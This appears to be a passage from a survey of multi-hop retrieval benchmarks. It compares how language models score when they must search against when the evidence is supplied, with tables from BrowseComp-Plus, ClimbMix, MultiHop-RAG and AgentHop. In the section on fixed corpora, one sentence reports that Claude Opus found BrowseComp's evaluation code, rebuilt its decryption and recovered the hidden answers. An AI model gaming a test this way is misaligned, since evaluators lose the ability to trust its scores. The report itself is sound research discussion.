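*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the same hard questions with and without the search step. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, answered 14.58% correctly when it searched with BM25, 35.42% when it searched with a stronger retriever, and 93.49% when it received all the evidence. The gap between searching and having all the evidence is much wider than the 24 points that HotpotQA's 2018 baseline lost on full Wikipedia, although the BrowseComp-Plus corpus has only about 100,000 documents. The gap is wider mainly because people wrote the questions so that the answers would be hard to find by searching.

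### Questions that name nobody

The questions come from BrowseComp, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025 to test agents on the live web. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. For each question, the writers started from a fact on the web and turned it into a set of clues.

One question asks for the by-name of a village named after a river and a walking stick. Between 2016 and 2023, a volunteer group from the village located and dated a very old lost bridge nearby. The village is Ancrum in Scotland, and its by-name is "Little Lovely".

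A HotpotQA bridge question usually names one of its two entities, so a searcher can start with that name. The Ancrum question names no person, place or organisation. A searcher has to pick the most distinctive clue, look for candidates that fit it, and check each one against the other clues. When Chen and colleagues used each full question as a single search query, the top five results contained 1.2% of the needed documents with BM25 and 14.5% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a strong dense retriever.

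### From 1,266 questions to 830

BrowseComp has no corpus and no list of supporting pages, so Chen and colleagues had to find the evidence themselves:

1. They gave each question and its answer to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model with web search, and asked it for a page supporting each clue. It produced nothing usable for 124 questions.
2. They downloaded the pages, and dropped 137 more questions because at least one page did not exist or would not download.
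3. Fourteen university students checked that the pages supported every clue and together settled the answer. If the evidence fell short, they searched for more for at least 20 minutes before giving up. Of the remaining 1,005 questions, 830 passed.
4. To add distractors, GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, and the team collected up to 100 Google results for each.

The resulting corpus has 100,195 web documents, averaging about 5,200 words each. Each question has on average 6.1 evidence documents, each supporting at least one clue. Chen and colleagues use "gold" only for the 2.9 that contain the final answer, so their evidence documents correspond to HotpotQA's gold paragraphs. Like a pooled corpus, this one is certain to contain the evidence for every question.

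The filter removed about a third of BrowseComp, and the remaining questions are probably easier than the removed ones. For each remaining question, either a 2025 model that knew the answer or a student making a moderate effort could find supporting pages. Some of the removed questions were presumably faulty, but others may have had evidence that is hard to reach. HotpotQA's filter instead removed easier questions, those that a baseline could already answer.

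The filter also means that a good reader should get nearly all the questions right in the oracle setting, because the students kept a question only if its documents were enough to answer it. This makes the benchmark useful for measuring how much accuracy models lose when they have to search, but we can learn little from its oracle score about how well they handle incomplete or contradictory evidence.

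### The central comparison

In the search condition, the model could search any number of times, and each search returned the first 512 tokens (roughly 400 words) of each of five documents. Recall is the share of a question's evidence documents that the model's searches returned over the whole run. In the oracle condition, which Chen and colleagues ran for two models, the model received all the labeled evidence documents. GPT-4.1 judged all the answers.

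| Model | Correct, BM25 | Correct, dense retriever | Correct, evidence supplied | Recall, dense retriever | Searches per question, dense retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.90% | 70.12% | – | 78.98% | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.28% | 63.49% | – | 73.24% | 24.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.58% | 35.42% | 93.49% | 36.89% | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.49% | 10.36% | 83.25% | 7.80% | 0.9 |

Accuracy rises with recall. GPT-4.1's figures fit the accounting identity under the crude assumption that it is right 93.49% of the time when its searches find all the evidence and never right otherwise. It would then need full evidence for 38% of the questions to score 35.42%, and its recall was 36.89%. The match is partly luck, because recall gives partial credit for questions where it found only some of the evidence, and a model sometimes answers correctly without all of it.

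The models' scores are closer when the evidence is supplied. With the dense retriever, GPT-4.1 answered more than three times as many questions correctly as Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. With the evidence, it led by 10 percentage points. Part of that lead is unrelated to reasoning, because the evidence for 50 questions was too long for Qwen3-32B. On the other 780, Qwen3-32B was right about 89% of the time. However, scores near 100% leave little room for differences, and across all 830 questions Qwen3-32B still made more than twice as many errors as GPT-4.1.

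GPT-5 had the highest score with search in the experiment, but it was 23 points below GPT-4.1's score with all the evidence supplied. GPT-4.1 does not reason at length before it answers, so connecting the facts can't have been the main difficulty once they were all supplied. People checked the 54 questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong and confirmed that the supplied documents did answer them.

### What else changes when the evidence is supplied

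GPT-4.1 scored 35.42 with search and 93.49 with all evidence supplied. The difficulty of finding documents explains only part of this 58-point gap, because the two conditions also differ in other ways.

In the supplied-evidence test, GPT-4.1 received only documents that bear on the question, with no distractors, so it did not have to decide what to ignore. Search results contain many irrelevant pages, and some describe people or places that fit several clues. In an experiment by Barati and colleagues, distractors lowered Llama 3.1 70B's answer F1 on HotpotQA by about 20 points. GPT-4.1 would therefore probably score below 93.49% if a search returned all the evidence along with irrelevant pages.

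The search tool also returned only the first 512 tokens of each document, and for 13.5% of the questions the answer never appears in those excerpts. When Chen and colleagues added a tool that opens full documents, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.42% to 43.61%, although the model opened fewer than two documents per question. Qwen3-32B hardly used the tool and gained about 1 point. The cutoff accounts for at least 8 points of GPT-4.1's 58-point gap between search and supplied evidence.

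The BM25 scores have a further problem. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, argue that the low scores of earlier BM25 baselines came mainly from poor settings and from returning too few results. BM25 scores a document on each query word with a formula that usually takes this form:

weight of the word × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + b·L/A))

Here f is how often the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length and A is the average length. k₁ controls how much repeated mentions count. At the common default of 0.9, ten mentions in a document of average length count only 1.7 times as much as one. At 25, the value Hsu and colleagues chose, they count 7.4 times as much as one. b controls how strongly the formula penalises long documents. A low value suits short passages, but in a collection of long web pages it favours those that contain many of the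 query's words by chance.

On a sample of 100 questions, changing BM25's defaults (k₁ = 0.9, b = 0.4) to k₁ = 25 and b = 1 raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 64% to 82%. Hsu and colleagues also let the model browse up to 1,000 results per search and open the documents it chose. With these changes, GPT-5 reached 74.6% with BM25, slightly more than its 73.0% with the dense retriever in the 2025 set-up. They had rejudged the 2025 answers with a different model, which raised the four scores they rechecked by 1.5 to 3 points. GPT-4.1's 14.58% therefore measures a badly configured word-matching search, and the 35.42% is the fairer starting point for the comparison.

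### Poor searching can be poor reasoning

The models in the table used the same retriever over the same corpus, but their recall ranged from 8% to 79%. They differed in how they searched. Qwen3-32B searched less than once per question on average, although it was instructed to use the tool. The results therefore don't show that the models of 2025 could reason well and only lacked a good search engine.

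The effect is clearest in gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort. Raising the effort from low to high, with the same dense retriever, increased its searches from 1.9 to 23.9 per question, its recall of the evidence from 17% to 49% and its accuracy from 13% to 35%. Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness of open models like Qwen3-32B to trouble combining reasoning with search.

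The quality of the searches matters too. Hsu and colleagues compared runs of GPT-5.5, which answered 83.1% of the questions with BM25, and Claude Opus 4.7, which answered 69.8%. Both models sometimes guessed a candidate and searched for it by name. When the guess didn't fit the clues, GPT-5.5 tended to drop it and return to the question, while Opus 4.7 often kept searching for more about the same candidate. The system that used up its searches on William Cooper Nell's marriage when the question was about Frederick Douglass behaved similarly to Opus 4.7.

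Models also fail to use some of the evidence their searches return. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the ranked lists contained 94.7% of the evidence documents, but the model saw excerpts from only 73.6% and opened or cited 58.9%. The 94.7% figure is generous because each list can hold 1,000 documents and GPT-5.5 searched 13.5 times per question on average. The lists could therefore cover up to 13% of the corpus, and the model never looked at most of the documents in them.

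A comparison in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* suggests the same thing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 69.0% of the questions correctly with the dense retriever and 80.0% when it searched the raw text with shell commands. In 176 cases, only the shell commands led to a correct answer. The retriever had returned no document containing the answer in just 34 of these. In 59, it had returned every such document, though the excerpts shown to the model may sometimes have left out the relevant passage.

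The oracle condition removes the model's share of this work as well as the retriever's. For the Ancrum question, it supplies the pages about Ancrum, so the model never has to come up with the village itself. GPT-4.1's score of 93.49% is good evidence that it can read and connect facts from several long documents, but not that it could work out what to look for.

### The case for a fixed corpus

Chen and colleagues built their corpus because scores on the live web don't separate the model's performance from the search engine's. Researchers cannot inspect how the engine ranks pages, and both the engine and the pages can change at any time, so two models tested a month apart may get different results for the same search. Without a known set of documents, researchers also cannot calculate recall, so they cannot tell whether a model that answered wrongly failed to find the evidence or misread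 it. The searches also cost money, which discourages repeated experiments.

The software around the model also varies. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, states that its BrowseComp scores are not strictly comparable because this software differs between models.

Answers can also leak onto the web. *Projecting BrowseComp-Plus onto ClimbMix* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which Claude Opus found BrowseComp's evaluation code, rebuilt its decryption step and recovered the hidden answers from a copy of the dataset. An agent that can search only a fixed collection can't do this unless the collection contains the benchmark.

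With a fixed corpus, researchers can change one part of a system and keep everything else the same. For example, replacing BM25 with the dense retriever raised GPT-5's score by 14 points on the same questions and documents. Such experiments are the strongest argument for BrowseComp-Plus, and they do not depend on whether the corpus resembles the web.

### Is the curated corpus too easy?

The usual objection is that a curated corpus makes search easier than it is in practice. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues point out that people or programs selected both the evidence and the distractors for particular questions, and compare this to picking documents from a prepared set. A real collection is far larger and isn't built around the questions.

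Chen and colleagues anticipated this and enlarged their corpus with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They describe the new corpus as about ten times larger, but they count 9,771,311 documents in it, nearly a hundred times as many as before. With the larger corpus, the dense retriever's recall among the top 100 results fell from 47.7% to 37.6%, while BM25's rose from 4.7% to 8.0%, probably because the extra text improved its estimates of how rare each word is.

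BrowseComp-Plus concludes that a larger corpus would not change how retrievers or agents rank, and that 100,000 documents are enough. The evidence is thin. It reports results on the larger corpus for only two agents, Qwen3-32B and Search-R1, and neither scored above 11% on either corpus. Both search only once or twice per question, so their results can't show how the larger corpus would affect an agent that searches twenty times. Even in this test, the dense retriever's lead over BM25 with Qwen3-32B shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7 on the larger corpus.

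A stronger agent can lose much more accuracy as the corpus grows. The shell-command agent in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* had already lost accuracy at 200,000 documents and fell to 37.5% at 400,000. It made 122 tool calls per question and reached its limit on 20 of the 100 questions. IndexAct maintained its accuracy up to 800,000 documents.

### The same questions over 553 million documents

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tested the objection more directly by moving the questions to a corpus that nobody had built for them. ClimbMix is a collection of 553 million web documents that NVIDIA released for training language models. The team could not assume that it contained the evidence, so they checked each question in stages:

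1. An agent broke the question into the separate facts it depends on, usually five to eight, and searched ClimbMix for a document stating each one. It judged 326 of the 830 questions answerable from what it found.
2. The agent then kept only the questions for which ClimbMix supported every fact, including facts that merely confirm the answer. This left 65.
3. A different agent answered all 65 correctly when it received the supporting documents.
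4. The team checked these by hand and kept 57.

Requiring support for every fact eliminated 261 of the 326 answerable questions, largely because many of them include facts that only confirm the answer. One question asks for a film based on a non-fiction book and gives clues about the story, the director and the author's birth year. The film, *12th Fail*, can be identified from ClimbMix, but no document that the agent found gives the author's birth year, so the team dropped the question. The 57 remaining questions are unusually well documented and may not represent the other 773.

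Because the questions are the same, the two corpora can be compared directly. Each model used the same BM25-based search tools on both.

| Model | Correct, curated corpus | Correct, ClimbMix | Recall, curated corpus | Recall, ClimbMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.0% | 80.7% | 84.3% | 21.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.3% | 15.8% | 24.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 14.0% | 12.3% | 19.3% | 2.6% |

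All three models did worse on ClimbMix, which supports the objection, but the differences in accuracy were small, at three, six and one questions out of 57. GPT-5.6 Sol also made 63% more tool calls on ClimbMix (98 per question against 60), which is better evidence that the search was harder. Gemma 4 made slightly fewer, apparently because it gave up. It reported having too little evidence in 39 of its 57 answers.

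The large fall in recall exaggerates the difficulty. ClimbMix has about 117 relevant documents per question, against about 6 in the curated corpus, because many pages state the same fact. A model that has found one page about Ancrum's by-name gains nothing from finding thirty more, but its recall stays low unless it does. For this reason, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues do not expect recall on ClimbMix to track accuracy closely.

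Accuracy also has a weakness, at least for the strongest model, because GPT-5.6 Sol answered 40 of the 57 questions (70.2%) correctly without searching. If it still answered those 40 correctly when searching, search added nine correct answers on the curated corpus and six on ClimbMix, out of the 17 questions it had missed. That is a third fewer on the larger corpus, but with so few questions the true figure could be very different.

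When the team supplied the relevant ClimbMix documents, the agent that had scored 80.7% by searching answered all 57 questions correctly. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues conclude that the benchmark now tests retrieval and not reasoning. This holds for reasoning over evidence already found. But a model searching 553 million documents must also reason about what the clues imply to choose its next search, and the score reflects how well it does so.

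The live web is not necessarily harder than either fixed corpus. Steel.dev, a site that compiles benchmark results, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.2% on the original BrowseComp in 2026, higher than it scored with either fixed corpus on a shared set of 57 questions. The question sets differ, commercial search engines are much better than BM25, and leaked answers may also raise the live-web score.

### The gap at the end of 2026

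The best scores on the curated corpus have reached the 2025 oracle result. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.94% for GPT-5.4, with a recall of 94.47%. Its search tool retrieves passages of about 1,000 tokens and reranks them with a more precise model, but shows the agent only the most relevant snippet of each. The agent can then request the surrounding text.

They compared this tool with two earlier ones, Tongyi DeepResearch and OpenResearcher. GPT-5.4 was the agent for all three tools, which searched the same index of passages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the number of questions and documents in each benchmark. BrowseComp-Wikipedia consists of BrowseComp questions that can be answered from English Wikipedia.

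| Search tool | BrowseComp-Plus (830 questions, 100,195 documents) | BrowseComp-Wikipedia (232 questions, 6 million) | ClimbMix version (57 questions, 553 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.70 | 30.17 | 50.88 |
| OpenResearcher | 91.45 | 42.67 | 56.14 |
| CORE | 94.94 | 51.29 | 68.42 |

On the curated corpus, having to search now lowers a strong agent's score very little. GPT-5.4 with CORE did slightly better than GPT-4.1 did with all the evidence in 2025. Some of this improvement may come from memory, but much smaller models have made similar progress. Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B, an open model that Vuong and colleagues also tested, answered 4.58% of the questions correctly without tools and 80.12% with CORE, so it must have found nearly all its answers by searching.

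The gap is still wide on larger corpora. The three columns use different questions, so they cannot isolate the effect of corpus size, but size is clearly not the whole explanation. GPT-5.4 did better on ClimbMix than on Wikipedia, although ClimbMix has about 90 times as many documents. The Wikipedia benchmark has fewer than two relevant documents per question, while ClimbMix has about 117. A larger corpus adds competing pages, but it can also repeat the evidence, and an agent needs to find only one copy.

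The choice of search tool matters more when the corpus is harder. With GPT-5.4, CORE led OpenResearcher by 3.5 points on the curated corpus and by 12.3 points on the harder ClimbMix corpus, though the larger lead amounts to only seven questions.

The most recent comparison comes from an extended version of Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues' benchmark, which has 80 questions from BrowseComp-Plus and 204 from HotpotQA, all answerable from ClimbMix. The team reworded some questions to remove faults. Searching with BM25, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly answered 85% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions and 95% of the HotpotQA questions, missing 12 and 11 respectively. When given the evidence for the missed questions and no search tools, it correctly answered all 12 from BrowseComp-Plus and 10 of the 11 from HotpotQA.

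The model might have corrected a few of these errors on a second attempt without any help, and the team did not repeat the test on questions it had already answered correctly. Even so, supplying the evidence removed nearly all of the remaining errors. Having to search half a billion documents still lowers this model's score by up to about 15 points on BrowseComp-Plus questions, compared with about 5 on HotpotQA questions, which usually give the searcher a name to start from.

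## Missing evidence and misread evidence in current language models

GPT-4.1 answered 93% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly when it received all the evidence, so it lost most of its points while searching. Other studies disagree about whether this is typical. In some, models fail because a search misses part of the evidence, while in others they overlook or misuse documents they already have. The studies use different models, questions and criteria for whether the evidence was found.

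### One search over 609 news articles

MultiHop-RAG is a benchmark of questions about 609 news articles. Each question depends on two to four facts from different articles and asks for a comparison, an order of events or an inference. Banerjee and colleagues cut the articles into 6,296 passages of up to about 200 words and searched once for each of 2,255 answerable questions, using the question as the query. The top ten passages contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%. They contained all the needed facts for only 8% of the inference questions.

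Models then answered much smaller samples of these questions under two conditions. In one, the model received every article that contains evidence plus 20 others, about 58,000 tokens in total. In the other, it received the top passages from the search over all 609 articles. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Questions | Evidence articles plus 20 others | Top 10 passages | Top 200 passages |
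|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 82 | 60 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 68 | 36 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 80 | 44 | 70 |
| GLM-5.2 | 200 | 88 | 53 | 72.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 75 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 200 | 75.5 | 43.5 | 51 |

The models scored 22 to 36 points lower with ten retrieved passages than with whole articles. Banerjee and colleagues warn that the two conditions are not matched, because models given whole articles receive 22 to 24 of them, while the search covers 609. A fairer test, which they leave to future work, would search only the articles supplied in the whole-article condition.

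In a matched comparison on another benchmark, five models received either 11 whole scientific papers or a few paragraphs retrieved from the same 11. On 38 answerable questions, the models scored 5 to 13 points higher out of 100 with the whole papers. The larger search pool in MultiHop-RAG may therefore explain much of the gap there. But each of these 38 questions concerns only one paper, which also made the search easier.

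Banerjee and colleagues write that more than 90% of inference questions are "doomed before the LLM is even called" when the model receives ten passages. This is true only of answers that rest on all the marked evidence. On the 50 questions that GPT-5 answered, the search found all the needed facts in the top ten for 28%. If GPT-5 is right 82% of the time when it has the evidence, the accounting identity gives

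a0 = (0.60 − 0.28 × 0.82) / 0.72 ≈ 0.51

so it answered about half of the remaining questions correctly too. The same calculation gives 30% for Gemini 3 Flash and 24% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 50 questions, 37 ask for a comparison or an order of events, and many of these probably have only two plausible answers.

With 200 passages, the search found all the needed facts for 90% of the 50 questions, so missing evidence should cost a model at most about 10 points. GPT-5 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 none, but GLM-5.2 lost 15.5 and Nemotron 24.5. If the search did about as well on their 200 questions, at least 5 of GLM-5.2's lost points and 14 of Nemotron's have another cause. The paper's title, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, therefore describes GPT-5's results better than Nemotron's. The amount of text was similar in both conditions, but the passages came without the rest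 of their articles, and the irrelevant ones resembled the question more than randomly chosen articles would.

Reading scores also depend on the prompt. Banerjee and colleagues gave models whole articles and found that asking them to cite the lines supporting their answers raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 82% but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 75% to 54%. Few answers came with complete citations. With this prompt, GPT-5 answered 86% of the questions correctly, but it both answered correctly and cited every marked line for only 28%. Some of this gap may come from strict scoring, since a model gets no credit for citing a different line that states the same fact.

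*BRIDGE* (Xiang, Han and Ding, 2026) found a similar loss on questions about single scientific papers that combine text, tables and figures. Gemini 3 scored 4.15 out of 5 for accuracy when it received the paper directly, and about 2.4 when it received only the three pages that a retriever ranked highest. As in the news experiment, the search ran once and returned a fixed amount of text, so the result doesn't show what a model could find if it chose its own queries.

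### Evidence that a better query could have found

Wei and colleagues studied an agent that chooses its own queries, and their experiment added only a checklist of sub-questions. If the agent finds a missing passage with the checklist, the original agent could have found it too. But a passage that the agent misses both times wasn't necessarily out of the retriever's reach, because an untried query might have worked.

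The agent searches once before writing the checklist, so that the results can shape the items. It then searches for one open item at a time, records the supporting passages, and answers when no items remain open. Both agents use GPT-4o-mini and may search for up to 15 rounds.

Wei and colleagues sorted each wrong answer on 1,000 MuSiQue questions into one of four categories, checking them in this order:

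1. Judge error: the answer contains the reference answer, but the language-model judge rejected it.
2. Gave up: the agent declined to answer.
3. Reasoning error: the agent retrieved all the needed passages and still answered wrongly, or it marked its checklist complete while a passage was missing.
4. Missing evidence: the agent never retrieved at least one needed passage, and none of the other categories applies.

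| Category | Original agent | Agent with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Judge error | 81 (15%) | 91 (17%) |
| Gave up | 36 (7%) | 70 (13%) |
| Reasoning error | 52 (9%) | 138 (26%) |
| Missing evidence | 382 (69%) | 234 (44%) |
| All wrong answers | 551 | 533 |

Missing evidence accounts for a larger share of the original agent's wrong answers as the chain gets longer, rising from 62% on two-step questions to 81% on four-step ones.

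Part of the fall from 382 to 234 in wrong answers labelled as missing evidence comes from a change of label. When the agent with a checklist marks it complete too early, its answer is counted as a reasoning error even though a passage is missing. When the original agent, which has no checklist, answers too early, the same mistake usually counts as missing evidence, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. If all 86 additional reasoning errors were of this kind, the number of wrong answers with a passage missing fell by 62 instead of 148. Passages may also be missing in the 34 additional cases where the agent gave up, which would make the fall smaller still.

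The categories also don't show what caused each error, because an agent that never found a passage might have misread it anyway. With a second retriever, missing-evidence errors fell from 383 to 274, but accuracy rose only from 42.3% to 42.8%. Even allowing for the change of label, GPT-4o-mini probably gained little from the extra evidence.

### How often found evidence becomes a correct answer

*AgentHop* separately measures how well 19 models find evidence and how well they use it. Each of its 1,011 multiple-choice questions starts from one scientific paper, and the agent has to follow citations to the one or two gold papers that contain the answer. Limits on turns, tokens and tool use stop it from reading everything. Recall is the share of questions for which the agent read at least one section of every gold paper. Conversion rate is the share of those questions that it answered correctly.

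In the accounting identity, recall is R and the conversion rate is a1, so the published scores also determine a0. They also give a rough estimate of the gain from each improvement. An agent would gain a1 − A if it found every gold paper and a1 stayed the same. It would gain R(1 − a1) if it always answered correctly after reading the gold papers. The table combines the one-paper and two-paper questions, and its last three columns are calculated this way.

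| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Conversion rate | Correct without reading all gold papers | Gain from perfect finding | Gain from perfect use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 82% | 96% | 57% | 7 points | 3 points |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 83% | 73% | 90% | 63% | 7 points | 7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 83% | 86% | 34% | 9 points | 11 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 71% | 92% | 39% | 15 points | 6 points |
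| Gemma 4 31B | 65% | 58% | 82% | 42% | 17 points | 11 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44% | 68% | 57% | 16% | 13 points | 29 points |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 have almost the same accuracy but different weaknesses. Sonnet 4.6 would gain most from finding more of the papers, while Opus 4.6 would gain slightly more from using them better than from finding more. Kimi K2.5 finds the papers about as often as Sonnet 4.6 but answers far fewer questions correctly. Paired tests on the two-paper questions could distinguish only the best and worst models by conversion rate, so the difference between the two Claude models in using evidence may be due to chance. They differ more in recall.

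The estimated gain from finding papers better is probably too high, because the questions whose papers an agent missed are likely to be harder. Some of the apparent gain from using the papers better also comes from other problems. An agent that runs out of its budget before answering is marked wrong even if it has read the right papers, and Opus 4.6 hit the token limit on 6.7% of questions. An agent can also get credit for finding a paper when it has only read a section without the evidence.

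GPT-5.3 Codex correctly answered 63% of the questions for which it had not read all the gold papers. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, and the model scored 48.6% without any tools. It may also have read one of two gold papers, or an abstract that gave part of the answer.

### Two documents among eighteen

In these experiments, models would still make some errors even with perfect search. Zhang and colleagues, who showed how paragraph order affects the MuSiQue scores of small open models, tried to find out whether models overlook documents or fail to connect them. One of their questions is which county Lloyd Dane's birthplace is in. One gold document describes Dane as a racing driver from Eldon, Missouri, and the other places Eldon in Miller County. The other 16 documents are distractors, such as one on the Minsk Region in Belarus.

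The 18 documents were divided into three blocks of six, and the positions of the two gold documents were varied. The table shows exact-match scores for two of the models.

| Position of the two gold documents | Ministral-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the first block | 29.7 | 35.7 |
| Both in the middle block | 18.7 | 28.2 |
| Both in the last block | 15.0 | 27.6 |
| One in the first block, one in the middle | 21.5 | 30.1 |

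Moving the documents further apart within a block usually changed the score by no more than 3 points. Earlier studies had found that accuracy falls steadily with distance, but here the block mattered much more than distance. Zhang and colleagues call the result in the last row the "weakest link effect", because the score seems to depend on the document that is harder to notice. The name is a little too strong, since Ministral-8B's 21.5 is about halfway between its score for the middle block and the average of its scores for the two blocks (24.2).

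To test whether models were overlooking documents, Zhang and colleagues added an instruction that names the two gold documents by number. It raised scores by 5 to 11 points in the last block and by 2 to 7 in the first. For Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered roughly 10 of the 17 points the model lost when distractors were added, so failing to notice the documents seems to explain much of this loss. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the instruction also cuts the number of documents to consider from 18 to two, which may make the facts easier to connect.

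The models lost more points before any distractors were added. With only the two gold documents, their exact-match scores ranged from 20 to 45. A more lenient scoring method would add about 8 to 15 points, and some of MuSiQue's reference answers are wrong. Even so, these models probably often fail to connect two facts when the supplied documents contain both.

Position matters less on NeoQA's fictional news stories. Many of its questions ask about separate facts, such as two dates, and a model can find each without the other, whereas the Dane question requires finding the birthplace before the county. An instruction naming the wrong documents also lowered scores on MuSiQue but not on NeoQA. However, NeoQA gives answer options, which may help the model find the right text.

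The reasoning that let Qwen3-8B cope with distractors used about six times as many output tokens on NeoQA. Stronger models may have little trouble with the position of evidence. Banerjee and colleagues hid two linked facts among up to a million characters of unrelated sentences. For example, the model had to name the smart wearable launched by a company based in Mumbai, using one line that named the product and another that gave the company's location. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% correctly at every length. The unrelated sentences shared few words with the facts, so the test was probably easier than searching through similar documents.

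### Distractors that differ in one detail

A model can also notice the right documents and still follow the wrong ones. Bhuiya and colleagues tested this in 2024 with false chains like the one that misled GPT-4 about *Spy Hunter*. They built the chains as follows, using as an example a question about how many people can fit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games:

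1. Split the question into two steps, which ask for the arena and then its capacity.
2. Change one detail, here "home games" to "playoff games".
3. Have GPT-4 write a fake paragraph for each changed step. One says that the team played its playoff games at Maple Leaf Arena, and the other that this arena holds 4,500 spectators.
4. Replace two of HotpotQA's original distractors with the fake paragraphs, so that the model still receives ten.

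The real arena, the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, seats 3,677. The fake paragraphs do not contradict this, but a reader who ignores the word "home" finds a complete chain to the wrong answer. The table shows answer F1 before and after adding one or two such chains. Each column uses different questions, so the starting scores differ.

| Model | Two fake paragraphs | Four fake paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
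| GPT-3.5 | 76.6 to 56.0 | 78.5 to 43.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 66.1 to 53.9 | 72.7 to 51.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67.9 to 50.1 | 68.7 to 43.4 |
| GPT-4 | 87.1 to 79.9 | 91.1 to 77.0 |

The evidence was complete each time, so search cannot explain these losses. Bhuiya and colleagues also asked five people to answer 49 of the altered questions, and concluded that the fake paragraphs do not affect humans. The support for this conclusion is weak. Individual participants were right 70.6% of the time, even though they saw only the relevant sentences and had answer options. The study didn't test people on the same questions without the fake text, so it can't show whether that text misled them.

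These results are mainly of historical interest, since the 2026 models that Tao and colleagues tested did well on questions with such chains.

### Which findings conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. If an agent opens the wrong section of a gold paper, the evidence counts as found under the main measure in *AgentHop*, but Banerjee and colleagues would count it as missing. On two-paper questions, GPT-5.4 read some section of both gold papers 64% of the time, but read sections containing the evidence in both 45% of the time.

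Banerjee and colleagues, like Wei and colleagues, find that wrong answers often lack part of the evidence. Banerjee and colleagues searched only once for each question, so their low coverage doesn't show that the retriever couldn't have found the missing facts. A second query written after reading the first results might have found many of them.

Most findings that attribute errors to misread evidence come from weaker models. With complete evidence and many distractors, GPT-5 answered 82% of the MultiHop-RAG questions correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B averaged 23% on MuSiQue. The questions and scoring also differ, so the gap is only a rough guide to the difference between the models. The stronger GPT-6.1 Sol corrected nearly all its errors once it had the evidence, so its losses came almost entirely from failing to find it. Kimi K2.5 and Nemotron lost many points by failing to use the evidence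 correctly.

Researchers disagree about why a model can answer each step of a question but not the whole. Bhuiya and colleagues found this failure on 25% of the questions they gave Llama-2-13B and attributed it to difficulty combining information. Zhang and colleagues argue that such failures often happen because the model overlooks a document, since naming the documents raises its score. Neither experiment settles the question. A separate step usually names the person or place to look up, so it also helps the model notice the right document. A better test would give the same model both the separate steps and the whole question, with only the gold documents present. If it still failed on the whole question, overlooking a document among distractors could not be the reason.

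## Questions that models can answer from memory

HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue all take their facts from Wikipedia, and language models train on Wikipedia. A model may therefore be able to give the answer to a question, or one of the facts behind it, without any documents. In *From Crawled to Published*, Chen, Bilal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, 100 HotpotQA questions without documents. It answered 67% correctly, compared with 86% when it used their search system.

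The questions a model can answer from memory depend on when its training data end. In *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three Qwen models movie and sports questions written in March 2024, without documents. Qwen2-72B, whose data end in June 2023, got 24% of the movie questions right. Qwen3-32B, whose data end in mid-2024, got 44%, although it is less than half the size. On sports questions about fast-changing facts, accuracy rose from 4% to 27%. Better general ability probably explains some of the rise, but a model can hardly infer a result it never read about. HotpotQA's articles date from 2017, so every current model could have learned them.

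### Scores without documents

A closed-book test gives the model only the question. The table shows the answer F1 scores that *Hi-Q* (2026), Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, and Salemi and colleagues reported for four models.

| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.4 | 33.5 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.7 | 28.8 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.3 | 42.8 | 26.1 |
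| GPT-5 | – | – | 37.6 |

MuSiQue's safeguards do not stop newer models from answering from memory. In 2021, a model without the paragraphs scored 4.6. GPT-5 scored 37.6 without them, which is within 5 points of Longformer's 2021 score with all 20 paragraphs.

These scores also include lucky guesses, as did the scores of the 2019 models that chose among candidate answers without reading the documents. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) told six models to guess when they had no documents, and estimated that random guessing would get about 3% of its questions right. Random guessing probably does better on HotpotQA because of its comparison questions.

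### Reading a score against the closed-book floor

Let S be a model's accuracy with documents and F its accuracy without them. The documents turned a wrong answer into a right one for at least S − F of the questions, and for at most 1 − F. For GPT-5-mini on HotpotQA, that is between 19% and 33%. If the model kept every answer it already knew, the share of unknown questions that it gained is

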